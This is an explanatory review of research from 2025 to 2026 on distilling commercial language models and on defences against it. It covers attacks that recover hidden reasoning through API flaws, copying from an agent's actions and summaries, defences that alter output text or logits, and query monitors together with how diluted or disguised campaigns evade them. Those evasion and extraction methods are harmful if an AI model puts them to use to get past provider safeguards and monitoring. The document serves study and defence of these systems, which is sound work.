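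Most of these gains did not require GPT-5.4 mini. For Qwen, training directly on R1's traces worked about as well as training on the synthetic traces, and for Llama it worked better on mathematics and science. An attacker who can download a model as strong as the target has little reason to copy the target. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect inversion to be most useful when the target is much stronger than any model whose traces the attacker can get.

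The inversion model trained on the small R1 copy is a better test of that situation, because the small copy solves only 32.6% of the JEEBench problems, compared with 85.1% for GPT-5.4 mini. Training students on the inversion model's synthetic traces worked better than training them on the small copy's own traces in five of the six comparisons. Compared with no training, though, the synthetic traces raised scores by only 2.0 to 6.2 points on MATH-500 and 0.2 to 3.3 on JEEBench, and both students got worse at programming.

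In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues targeted R1 itself so that they could compare the synthetic traces with the real ones. Qwen's score on JEEBench rose from 28.3% to 43.7% after training on R1's real traces, and to 36.3% after training on synthetic traces from the weaker inversion model. Hiding the reasoning would therefore have cut this attacker's gain by about half. When the attacker had R1's answers but no summaries, the score was 29.7%, barely better than with no training. On MATH-500 it was 66.4%, worse than with no training. In this case most of the attacker's gain came from the summaries, and a provider that withheld them too would have been much better protected.

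More queries also improved accuracy. With the inversion model trained on R1, Qwen scored 67.0% on MATH-500 when Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 of GPT-5.4 mini's answers and 80.8% when they used 15,000. Even 15,000 is far fewer than the millions of exchanges in the reported campaigns.

### When the copy gets further training

Zhang and colleagues stopped after fine-tuning, but a company building a competitive model would normally continue with reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did in its study. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that tests without this stage overstate how well defences work.

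They first compared the two kinds of training on mathematics problems. In almost every case reinforcement learning alone gave better accuracy than training on a stronger model's traces, but training on the traces first and then using reinforcement learning gave the best results. The traces increased the number of problems a student model could solve at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded those occasional successes until the student solved the problems reliably.

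This suggests that an imperfect trace is enough if it gets the student to the right answer often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further. Javaheri and colleagues tested this on an open target, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using summaries that described each step in words and included the main results but not the full derivations. A small public model with no special training for the task expanded the summaries into approximate traces. After fine-tuning, the student, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, did worse with these than with the real traces. After reinforcement learning, the two versions performed essentially the same on the two harder sets of problems, and both beat a student that had received only reinforcement learning. On easier school problems, the approximate traces sometimes made the student lose more of its earlier ability.

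The result was similar for two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers also tried Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, but had no full traces from it for comparison.

These findings match part of OpenAI's study, in which reinforcement learning also removed the advantage of exact traces except at the highest level of computation. They don't rule out the advantage OpenAI found at that level, because Javaheri and colleagues lacked the resources to run reinforcement learning on students with more than 3 billion parameters and tested only mathematics. A larger student working on long security tasks might make better use of details that a summary leaves out.

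### Learning from an agent's actions

A provider that hides a model's reasoning must still reveal the commands the model sends when it works as an agent, because the customer's software has to carry them out. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) tested whether a student model could learn from those commands without any of the reasoning behind them.

Researchers trained students on a stronger model's actions and left the space for reasoning empty. A second training term penalised each student for drifting from its earlier way of writing. When allowed to reason again after training, the students reasoned in their own style but acted more like the stronger model. Training on the actions of the public model Qwen3.6-27B raised a 4-billion-parameter student's success rate from 7% to 18% on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps. A 32-billion-parameter student improved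 from 12% to 25%. Adding short summaries of the reasoning brought the smaller student to 35%.

Kopiczko and colleagues then did the same with a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, using only its visible outputs and the summaries from its API. The 4-billion-parameter student's score rose from 7% to 48% on AppWorld and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software. These gains are much larger than those Zhang and colleagues got from GPT-5.4 mini, and are on the kind of work that MiniMax and Alibaba reportedly wanted to copy. A student can therefore still learn a great deal when the traces are hidden, though these figures don't show how much more it would have learned with access to the traces.

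As with trace inversion, the summaries were useful to the attacker. They are also the main thing customers get in place of the full reasoning, so a provider that removed them would strengthen its defence but leave users, who already object to how little they can see, with even less.

### Why customers hold encrypted reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning from developers made it harder for the model to use that reasoning later. A reasoning model often pauses to call a tool, such as a search engine, and continues when the result comes back. It does better and uses fewer tokens if it can see its reasoning from before the pause, so OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* advises developers to give the model access to it. With older APIs, the developer's program sent the whole conversation back with each request, but it couldn't include reasoning it had never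 received.

OpenAI's first solution was an API that stores the conversation on the company's servers and adds the hidden reasoning there. The developer Goedecke doesn't think keeping reasoning secret is necessarily wrong, but calls it "a bit underhanded" to promote this API as simply faster and easier when secrecy was a large part of the motive.

Some customers do not allow OpenAI to keep their data. For them, the API can return the model's reasoning in encrypted form, according to *websocket events* in OpenAI's developer documentation. The customer's program can't read the encrypted block, but it stores the block and sends it back with the next request. OpenAI then decrypts it, and the model continues from where it stopped.

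Encryption prevents the customer from reading the block, but the provider also has to control where it will accept the block. If the provider binds the block to one conversation, the reasoning can be used only to continue that conversation. Binding it to one account protects customers from each other, because reasoning often repeats private information from the request. Binding it to one model keeps the reasoning under the safeguards the provider designed for that model.

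In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not enforced these restrictions fully, and that outsiders could therefore recover hidden reasoning. The weakness endangered customers as well as providers, since the reasoning could include passwords and the keys that give programs access to other services, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*

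### The repairs

The researchers had warned the three companies in July, and each company changed its API before the findings became public. The Indian Express quotes Anthropic describing its changes as short-term mitigations. Tom's Hardware reported that the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks after the companies responded.

OpenAI tightened the separation between users, organisations and families of models. It also added checks that can hold back an answer if the text seems to expose hidden reasoning, even while the model is still writing it. Some of this work was unfinished in September because the versions of OpenAI's models that other companies host still needed the same protection.

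The GPT-6.2 models, which OpenAI released on 17 November, go further by tying each piece of reasoning to the exact conversation that came before it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. The API preserves the reasoning unless someone changes an earlier message, in which case it discards all the reasoning that followed that message. Older models with weaker safeguards can no longer read the new models' reasoning.

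This hurts honest developers. Programs that run long tasks often shorten or correct earlier messages to save tokens. With GPT-6.2, they would presumably lose reasoning that the customer has already paid for, and the model would then have to redo some of it.

Binding does not help if the model writes out its reasoning when a user asks. OpenAI therefore also trained its models to recognise and refuse such requests, and it uses classifiers to check inputs and outputs. But users often have good reasons to ask how a model reached its answer. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematician who asks for the steps of a proof. A company collecting training data might send the same request, and leaving out steps would make the answer worse for both. OpenAI says it trains its models to keep giving legitimate explanations, so the refusals protect the original wording of the reasoning more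 than its content.

### What the drop in successful attacks means

To measure the effect of its repairs, OpenAI ran automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses. It used six attacker models, none with inside access to the system, and combined the results.

| Reasoning that the attack tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
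| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

An adaptive test is more demanding than a fixed list of known attacks, because developers can easily build a defence that blocks a list. The drop is also too large to be due to chance in a test of any reasonable size. It is good evidence that GPT-6.2 resists these kinds of attack far better than its predecessor did. Under GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards, the attacks on earlier requests succeeded more than half the time (first column). OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI is adding some of the improvements to that model too.

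The test provides less evidence about attacks that OpenAI did not think of. The company chose the attacker models, decided what counted as success, and knew which weaknesses it had just fixed. Three companies that test their own products had all missed the flaw that Panfilov and colleagues found in 2026. A pooled average can also hide one attacker model that did much better than the rest.

Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can make many attempts. s1 needed only 1,000 traces. If every attempt were independent, collecting that many from earlier requests would take about 1,900 attempts at a success rate of 54.0% and 500,000 at 0.2%. For current requests, the number would rise from about 4,400 to 111,000. Alibaba's campaign against Claude reportedly reached nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, so half a million attempts is possible. But one attempt in OpenAI's test may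 have involved several requests, and an attacker who failed 499 times out of 500 would give the provider many chances to notice and close the accounts. A low success rate therefore protects a provider much more if the provider also watches for repeated failures.

The figures also do not cover copiers who never try to recover the hidden text. GPT-5.6 Luna's student learned from commands and summaries that the API returned as intended, and no improvement in encryption or refusal would have prevented this. A provider would have to change the visible text itself to make it less useful for training.

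## Altering a language model's text so that it teaches less, 2025 and 2026

Prediction Poisoning protected image classifiers by changing the probabilities they returned, so that these would push a copy's training in the wrong direction. Customers of a language model mostly receive text, so a provider who wants the same effect has to change the words. The answer must stay correct and the text readable, but a model trained on it should learn little or even get worse. Researchers have tried several methods since 2025, mostly on mathematics problems and with small public models instead of commercial ones.

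### Choosing words that harm a copy

A language model usually has several acceptable words to choose from at each step. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed favouring the ones that would do the most harm to a copy trained on them. The provider doesn't know which model the copier will train, so it estimates the harm with a small stand-in model of its own:

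1. Choose a set of problems that copies should do badly on, and calculate the gradient ∇ℓ of the stand-in's loss on them. This is the direction in which a change to the stand-in's parameters θ would raise the loss fastest.
2. Make two versions of the stand-in: a worse one, with its parameters moved a small step ε in that direction, and a better one, with them moved the opposite way.
3. Before the target writes each word, calculate the probability of every candidate under both versions. A candidate gets a positive score if it is more likely under the worse version, because training on it would move a copy towards that version.
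4. Combine the score with the target's own probability for the word, and draw the next word from the result.

For a candidate word *w*, the score is

Δ(*w*) = [log *p*(*w*; θ + ε∇ℓ) − log *p*(*w*; θ − ε∇ℓ)] / 2ε,

and the target writes *w* with probability

*P*(*w*) = exp(log *q*(*w*)/τ + λΔ(*w*)) / *Z*.

Here *p* is the stand-in's probability for the word and *q* is the target's, both given the text so far. The temperature τ controls how random the choice is, λ sets the strength of the defence, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. With λ = 0, the target generates text as usual.

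The score approximates how much the stand-in's loss would rise after one small training step on that word. Measuring the rise directly would take a separate training step and test for every word in the vocabulary. The two versions give all the scores at once and require running the small model only twice per word of text.

Suppose the target has written "$100 minus $95" and could continue with "is", "equals" or "leaves". The table uses τ = 1 and, to keep the numbers simple, ε = 0.1 (Savani and colleagues used 0.0001).

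| Word | Target's probability | Better stand-in | Worse stand-in | Score Δ | New probability, λ = 0.5 | New probability, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.44 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| equals | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| leaves | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | +2.03 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The score for "leaves" is (ln 0.15 − ln 0.10)/0.2, or 2.03. At λ = 1, its weight is 0.10 × e^2.03 = 0.76, compared with 0.45 for "is" and 0.20 for "equals", so the least likely of the three words becomes the most likely. The customer gets the same answer with any of them.

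### Accuracy and readability at different strengths

The main target was a 7-billion-parameter copy of R1, the stand-in was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the copy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the target scored 72%, and a copy trained on its ordinary text scored up to 52%. When the alteration was strong enough to reduce the target's accuracy by 4%, the copy's score fell to as low as 40%. Making the target's choice of words more random, until its accuracy fell by the same 4%, left the copy's score at about 52%.

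Stronger settings do more damage to both models. Savani and colleagues could push the copy's accuracy below its level before any training on the target's text while the target was still 70% accurate. Making the target's wording more random did this only when the target's accuracy had dropped to 20%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of about 40% for the copy and 20% for the target on school mathematics problems.

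The altered text can become odd in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. At a setting that left the target with 82.0% accuracy, one published solution reads normally apart from a slip and a stray "beverage" near the end. At 70.8%, another example opens with a run of unrelated words and includes a claim that the model's purpose is to provide a type of network request, but then solves the problem correctly. At 28.4%, most of the reasoning is nonsense in several languages. Ma and colleagues had a language model grade reasoning traces from 1 to 5 for coherence, naturalness and readability. The target's ordinary traces averaged 4.01, while those from antidistillation sampling averaged 2.71.

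### Rewriting the finished reasoning

Ma and colleagues, who also used rewritten traces to carry a watermark, let the target model finish its reasoning and then had a second model rewrite it. To find the best instruction for the rewriter, they had a language model propose candidates and scored each one by how much the rewritten traces lowered the accuracy of three small stand-in models. The highest-scoring instruction asked for dense, esoteric technical language.

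The target was the same 7-billion-parameter copy of R1, and the rewriter was OpenAI's public model gpt-oss-120b. The table shows the accuracy of copies trained on the original traces, the rewritten traces, or the final answers alone.

| Copy | School problems: original | Rewritten | Answers only | Competition problems: original | Rewritten | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
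| Llama, 3 billion | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% | 15.4% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 44.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% |

These are by far the largest losses that any of these defences caused. The target's own accuracy on school problems rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the rewriter, a much larger model, corrected some of its mistakes. A provider protecting its best model would have no better model to use as the rewriter. When a 7-billion-parameter model did the rewriting, the target's accuracy fell to 88.1%, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama copy still scored 30.2%. With gpt-oss-120b as both target and rewriter, the target's accuracy barely changed (93.5% to 93.3%), and the copy's fell from 54.5% to 19.9%.

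The copies learned little more from the rewritten traces than from the answers alone. A provider could get about the same protection on these tests by withholding the reasoning, without paying for a second model to rewrite every response. Rewriting lets customers see some reasoning, but in language chosen to be hard for a non-specialist to follow. The grading model rated the rewritten traces 3.73 for readability and the originals 3.96, but jargon may lower a language model's ratings less than a person's.

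The jargon alone doesn't explain the damage to copies. When Ma and colleagues told the target model to reason in the same kind of language from the start, copies trained on its traces came within 3% of those trained on ordinary traces. A second model changes something else when it reworks a finished solution, but the experiments don't identify what.

### Changing the logits

If an API returns logits, a copier can train on the target model's scores for every possible next word as well as on the text. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, tried to protect these scores. They start from the observation that "cold" may be the correct next word in two different texts while the other high-scoring words differ. Those words might include "wet" after a weather report and "fever" after a doctor's note. A copy can therefore learn something about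 the context from them that it can't learn from the correct word.

Information theory measures this as the conditional mutual information *I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*), the amount that the logits *Z* reveal about the preceding text *X* to someone who already knows the correct next word *Y*. It would be zero if the logits showed nothing except the correct word. Fang and colleagues multiply the logits by a matrix *M* before returning them, and train *M* to minimise

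cross-entropy(*MZ*, *Y*) + λ · cos(*g*, *g*′),

where *g* and *g*′ are the gradients that the original and altered logits would produce in a stand-in copy. The first term keeps the correct word on top. The second turns the copy's training in a different direction, the same aim as in Prediction Poisoning, and in one test the angle settled at about 102°.

They prove that no such matrix can increase the conditional mutual information. But an invertible matrix leaves it unchanged, and matrices of the form they use are generally invertible. In that case, the information remains and the protection comes from misleading the copy's training.

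On competition mathematics, the score of the target, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, fell from 53.8% to 50.4%. The score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen copy trained with the standard method fell from 50.8% to 44.0%. The largest loss was on school problems, where a 1.5-billion-parameter copy trained with another method fell from 62.9% to 51.0%. On MMLU, the losses were only about 1 to 4 percentage points.

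The copies also learned from correct solutions, as they had in the tests of nasty teachers. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 49.4% on competition mathematics when trained on those solutions alone, so a copier who noticed the damage could ignore the logits and lose only 1.4 points. Few providers could use the defence anyway, since many have restricted access to probabilities because of the risk of extraction.

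### A comparison of simpler defences

In March, *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine simpler defences using one standard test. The defences fall into three groups: perturbation, which paraphrases the answer; poisoning, which replaces a share of the answers with plausible wrong ones; and throttling, which removes the reasoning or cuts the answer short. The paper did not test antidistillation sampling or trace rewriting.

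The test uses two measures. Distillation effectiveness is the score of a copy trained on defended answers divided by the score of a copy trained on undefended answers, so 1 means no protection. Distillation cost is the share of its own score that the target loses. The target was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the copy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 10,000 answers. The table gives the copy's scores for mathematics (MATH-500), programming (HumanEval+) and conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10). The last column gives the target's average loss.

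| Defence | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation | Cost to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
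| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| At most 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| At most 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that greatly reduced what the copy learned, and it did so only in mathematics. Inserting wrong answers hurt customers more than copiers. At a rate of 30%, the target's mathematics score fell by 23.5% and the copy's by less than 2%. Paraphrasing broke some of the target's code without hindering the copying.

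The mathematics results are weaker evidence than they look, because the undefended copy may have learned nothing that a defence could take away. It scored 67.8% on MATH-500, while Zhang and colleagues' trace inversion experiments measured 71.2% for the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training. The two studies may have tested the model differently, and Jiang's main results give no score for the model without further training.

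Removing the reasoning lowered the target's mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%, although the defence acts only after the target has worked out its answer. Stripping the text probably lost or garbled many of the answers. Providers that hide reasoning in their products don't have this problem, so the figure is weak evidence about their products.

### Altered style for suspected copiers

All of these defences give every customer the altered output. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) changes only the answers to suspicious queries, and assumes that the provider already has some way of spotting them. The target model solves 200 problems in its normal style and again in an unusual one. The average difference in its internal activations (the numbers its layers compute) between the two styles is a "steering vector". Adding this vector while the model writes pushes it towards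 the unusual style.

The altered text takes one of four styles: informal notes, dense jargon, a digression about an unrelated problem, or a false start that reaches a wrong result before correcting it. A secret key determines the style for each request, so that a copier who repeats a question won't see a stable pattern.

When Google's Gemma 3 12B was the target, the accuracy of three copies on school problems fell by about 9% to over 11%. The strongest copy, based on Qwen3-8B, lost 6% to 7%. Digressions alone lowered one copy's accuracy by up to 32%. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions.

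The target's accuracy changed little, and its time to answer 20 problems rose from 200 to 236 seconds. Antidistillation sampling took 719 seconds on the same problems. It also left 10.4% of answers stuck in repetition and 19.5% without a final answer, compared with 0.5% and 1.0% for the altered styles. When the researchers discarded these faulty answers before training, the two defences harmed copies about equally.

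These losses are far smaller than those from trace rewriting, although both methods use jargon. The studies used different targets and copies, and Ma and colleagues trained their copies at a learning rate five times as high, which may have made bad examples more damaging.

### Copiers who clean, rewrite or mix the data

In almost all of these tests, the copier asks each question once and trains on the unedited answers. Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling against a copier who edits the traces first. The traces often contain repetitive passages, and deleting these significantly raised the copy's accuracy at every strength of the defence that kept the target's accuracy above 70%. The deletion required no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence. They also cite Allouah and colleagues, who found such defences much less effective against a copier who gives more weight to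 the most instructive traces.

Paraphrasing the altered text gave mixed results, apparently because the paraphrasing models differed. Ma and colleagues tried a small sentence-level paraphraser on their rewritten traces, and the copies got even worse. Ngo and Chattopadhyay likewise found that an older paraphrasing model failed to repair their altered answers. But when they had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model put the answers into plain, consistent prose, copies could learn from them easily. Answers that had been altered with digressions, false starts and jargon then made particularly good training material, because they were long and detailed. All of their experiments ran on a single graphics card, so a small laboratory could do this kind of repair. Nobody has reported the same test on rewritten traces, where it would fail if the rewriter had left out steps that the copy needs.

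The defence also weakens when the training data includes unaltered answers. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay altered up to half of a copy's training answers, it was about as accurate as with none altered, and the loss became pronounced only at 75%. A provider would therefore have to recognise most of a copier's queries, which is difficult when they arrive through a proxy network.

The harm seems to carry over to models unlike the stand-in. Savani and colleagues used a Qwen stand-in against a Llama copy. Trace rewriting lowered the accuracy of five copies that differed from all three stand-ins, including two that were already capable before training. Fang and colleagues tested only copies from the stand-in's own family. No copy in any of these studies had more than about 8 billion parameters, so the effect on commercial-size models is unknown.

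Further training is a greater threat to these defences. In their study of reinforcement learning, Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, with a 1.5-billion-parameter target and a 0.5-billion-parameter copy. They concluded that distillation defences break easily once the copy is also trained with reinforcement learning.

### Customers flagged by mistake

The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI also recommends that providers alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Ngo and Chattopadhyay argue for doing this secretly, because a banned copier knows at once and opens another account, whereas one who keeps receiving answers spends money on the data and discovers only after training that it is useless.

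Secrecy works against honest customers who are wrongly flagged. They could complain if the provider blocked their accounts, but they have no reason to suspect that it is giving them subtly worse answers. Even a good detector could wrongly flag many people. Suppose that 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to copiers, and that the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 copiers and 9,990 honest customers. Making the detector more sensitive, to reach the 75% of queries that the altered styles require, would generally increase the number of honest customers flagged.

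The harm to those customers would depend on what the provider changes. Ngo and Chattopadhyay did not measure it, but their examples show some of it. Altered answers were 27% longer on average, and customers usually pay by the token. A false start puts a wrong number before the right one, and a hurried reader or a program might use the wrong one. With stronger steering, one answer came out as $9.96 instead of $10. Deliberately wrong answers, as in Jiang's poisoning test, would be much worse for someone relying on the model for medical or security work.

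Some covert measures are already in use. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed the API silently adding descriptions of non-existent tools to some sessions. They warn that companies and regulators may come to rely on defences that have passed only weak tests. A provider that secretly degrades its answers would then be giving honest customers worse answers in exchange for protection that a determined copier could remove.

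## Limits, monitoring and identity checks on accounts, 2026

A provider can also try to stop copiers from collecting enough answers to train on. The simplest method is to limit how many requests each account may send, but this does little against a copier with thousands of accounts.

The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February averaged about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts, or 22 a day if the campaigns lasted a month. Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day averaged about 860 for each of its 3,500 accounts, or more if it did not use every account on the same day.

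Ordinary software can send that many requests. A coding agent that makes a request every 30 seconds reaches that number in about seven hours, and a support chatbot reaches it in 100 conversations of eight or nine replies. Real traffic can be heavier. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) used three hours of records, containing 2.2 million requests, from Chutes, a service that runs open models for its customers. The tests covered between 1,611 and 3,069 accounts. If those accounts sent most of the requests, they averaged a few hundred an hour each.

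A limit of 100 requests a day would stop the coding agent after 50 minutes. Under the same limit, Alibaba could have kept up its peak rate of 3 million exchanges a day with 30,000 accounts. By October, Anthropic was describing proxy networks that controlled hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. Spread across 200,000 accounts, Alibaba's peak rate would be 15 exchanges per account per day.

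### Testing all the traffic at once

PRADA and most other early monitors judged each account separately. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) instead test whether a batch of 1,500 queries, from any number of accounts, differs as a group from past traffic.

Their detector first turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. It then calculates a standard statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

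MMD² = average similarity among the new queries + average similarity among past queries − 2 × average similarity between new and past queries.

If the new queries have the same mix as the old ones, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing past traffic with itself, so it needs no examples of attacks.

Ordinary queries quickly dilute the signal. If a copier sends a share *ρ* of the queries, MMD² is *ρ*² times what it would be for the copier's queries alone. At a share of 5%, it falls to 1/400 of that value, while the random variation between batches stays about the same. The table shows how often the detector raised an alarm in tests with 14 pairings of attack queries and normal queries. Liu and colleagues adapted PRADA to the same test, along with a method based on Mahalanobis distance, another measure of how unusual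 a query is.

| Detector | False alarms | Copier sends 5% of queries | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

Most of the normal queries came from fixed benchmark collections, such as film reviews, whereas real traffic changes from week to week. Khilar (2026) tried the same kind of test on real conversations in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*. The test raised false alarms 11.6% of the time and caught 60% of campaigns made up of mathematics problems.

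### Finding accounts that deviate together

Khilar studied what a provider can learn from queries alone, without payment, network or device records that link the accounts. The data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between real people and ChatGPT. Khilar treated each anonymised internet address as an account and replaced 50 of them with simulated members of a campaign. Together the 50 sent about 1,640 queries a week, but each sent about as many as an ordinary user, so none stood out by volume.

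The monitor works through one week at a time:

1. Summarise each account's queries as a "fingerprint" of the topics it asks about.
2. Subtract the normal pattern of the previous four weeks, and rescale the result so that topics that always vary a lot don't dominate.
3. Compare every account with every other, and pick out the group whose fingerprints deviate from normal in the same way.
4. Score the group, and raise an alarm if the score is higher than in nearly all past weeks.

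The score is the logarithm of the ratio of how tightly the group's queries cluster around a broad topic to how many of them are near-copies of each other. Ordinary groups often send near-copies, for instance when a company's scripts fill in a template, and this lowers their score.

This basic version failed when Khilar mixed ordinary queries into the campaign. Suppose a fingerprint has only two numbers, and an account that sends only mathematics queries deviates from normal by (6, 2). If half of its queries are ordinary, the deviation shrinks to about (3, 1). The basic version measures the similarity of two accounts by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, so two undiluted accounts score 6 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 40, but two diluted ones score only 10. A single unrelated account that asks about cooking and deviates by (1, 7) scores 50 when compared with itself, which diverts the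 monitor from the campaign.

An improved version, hollowed selection, leaves out each account's comparison with itself, scales all deviations to the same length, and removes any drift that all accounts share. Dilution changes a deviation's length but not its direction, so the two diluted accounts now match perfectly.

### What the monitor caught

Khilar developed the method on 24 weeks of data, then fixed every setting and ran it once on 17 later weeks. The table gives the share of tests in which each version raised an alarm in those later weeks.

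| Added to an ordinary week | Basic version | Hollowed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Mathematics problems from a training dataset | 86% | 100% |
| The same campaign, half of it ordinary queries | 0% | 57% |
| Real users' prompts, selected to be hard to detect | 0% | 4% |
| An honest team running a mathematics benchmark from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% |
| An honest team running it from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% |

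Hollowed selection caught 50% to 57% of half-ordinary campaigns in three repetitions, 89% with a different model for comparing queries, and 96% when it examined all of a week's accounts together. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost nothing in the development weeks.

An alarm identifies only part of a campaign. In the development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts that the basic version picked out belonged to the campaign, but they made up only 12% to 31% of it. Comparing accounts is more useful when the provider already has a lead from another source. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar could recover 96% to 100% of them, although this test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size.

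The biggest weakness is poor detection when campaigns make up a small share of accounts. The simulated campaigns made up 14% to 50% of the accounts examined. When they made up 2.5% or less, no version both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. Even the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would be 2.4% of the accounts on a service with a million.

The monitor's threshold also needs to be set from weeks that contain no campaign traffic. When those weeks already contained some, hollowed selection's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%. Khilar considers this contamination the most serious threat to all the detectors in the study.

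### Honest groups that look like campaigns

In the last two rows of the table, the monitor reacted to customers who did nothing wrong. Several accounts working through a benchmark look the same as several accounts collecting training data, because both send many varied questions on one topic. Students with the same homework or employees who share a set of prompts can also resemble a campaign. Khilar calls this benign coordination and argues that a monitor can detect a campaign only if it stands out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week.

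Suppose that in one week out of ten, some group of real users behaves exactly as a campaign would, and that the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks. A monitor that caught half of all campaigns would also raise a false alarm in half of the weeks with such a group, or 5% of all weeks. To stay within 1%, it can catch at most 10% of campaigns. In general, if such groups appear with probability π and the permitted false alarm rate is α, no monitor can catch more than a fraction α/π of campaigns. Unlike Canetti and Karchmer's proof about covert learning, this bound needs no cryptographic assumption, but it does require the real users and the campaign to behave identically.

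The customer requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek reportedly forwarded to Claude come closest to meeting that condition, because they came from ordinary users. Khilar did not simulate this case. A provider might still notice the odd mix of many people's conversations in one account.

Khilar's measure of how much ordinary users coordinate roughly doubled between the two periods, so a provider would have to keep measuring this coordination in its own records.

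### What a less visible campaign learns

A copier who hides among ordinary users may collect less useful data. To measure this, Khilar trained a very small language model (360 million parameters) on the answers that 3,000 queries from each campaign would return. Before this training, the model solved 3.5% of a set of school mathematics problems.

| Campaign | Gain in accuracy | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
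| Mathematics problems from a dataset | 10.4 points | Caught nearly every week |
| Half mathematics, half ordinary queries | 7.6 points | Caught in about half of weeks or more |
| Problems rewritten to sound like real users | 4.4 points | Evaded every detector |
| Real users' prompts, selected to be hard to detect | 2.2 points | Almost never caught |

The campaigns that escaped every detector therefore kept at most 42% of the gain. The copier in this experiment had trouble finding prompts that were both useful and typical of real users, but a company that forwards its own customers' requests has plenty of them.

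These differences are small in absolute terms, since 4.4 points is about 18 of 400 problems. The result also depends on what the copy has already been trained on. A Qwen model with 500 million parameters, which had already learned some mathematics, gained 9.8 points from 100 problems and no more from 900, and ordinary-looking prompts worked just as well. Companies in the reported campaigns start from much stronger models, so they may lose little by disguising their prompts when they only want to bring out a skill that the model partly has.

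Weekly monitoring can also be too slow. The monitor usually detected the plain mathematics campaign in its first week, but by then the small model had gained 8.8 points, more than half of the 15.9 it gained from 10,000 queries.

### Recognising the software behind the accounts

A copier with thousands of accounts needs a program to assign each request to an account. In a November study, Khilar calls this program a dispatcher and tries to recognise it from the times when a request arrives and when its answer finishes, both of which every provider can record. The method doesn't use the content of the requests.

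Suppose eight workers share 40 accounts, and each worker waits for an answer before sending its next request. Different accounts are busy at different moments, but never more than eight at once. One of Khilar's statistics measures this regularity:

*R* = variance of the number of busy accounts ÷ sum of each account's own variance.

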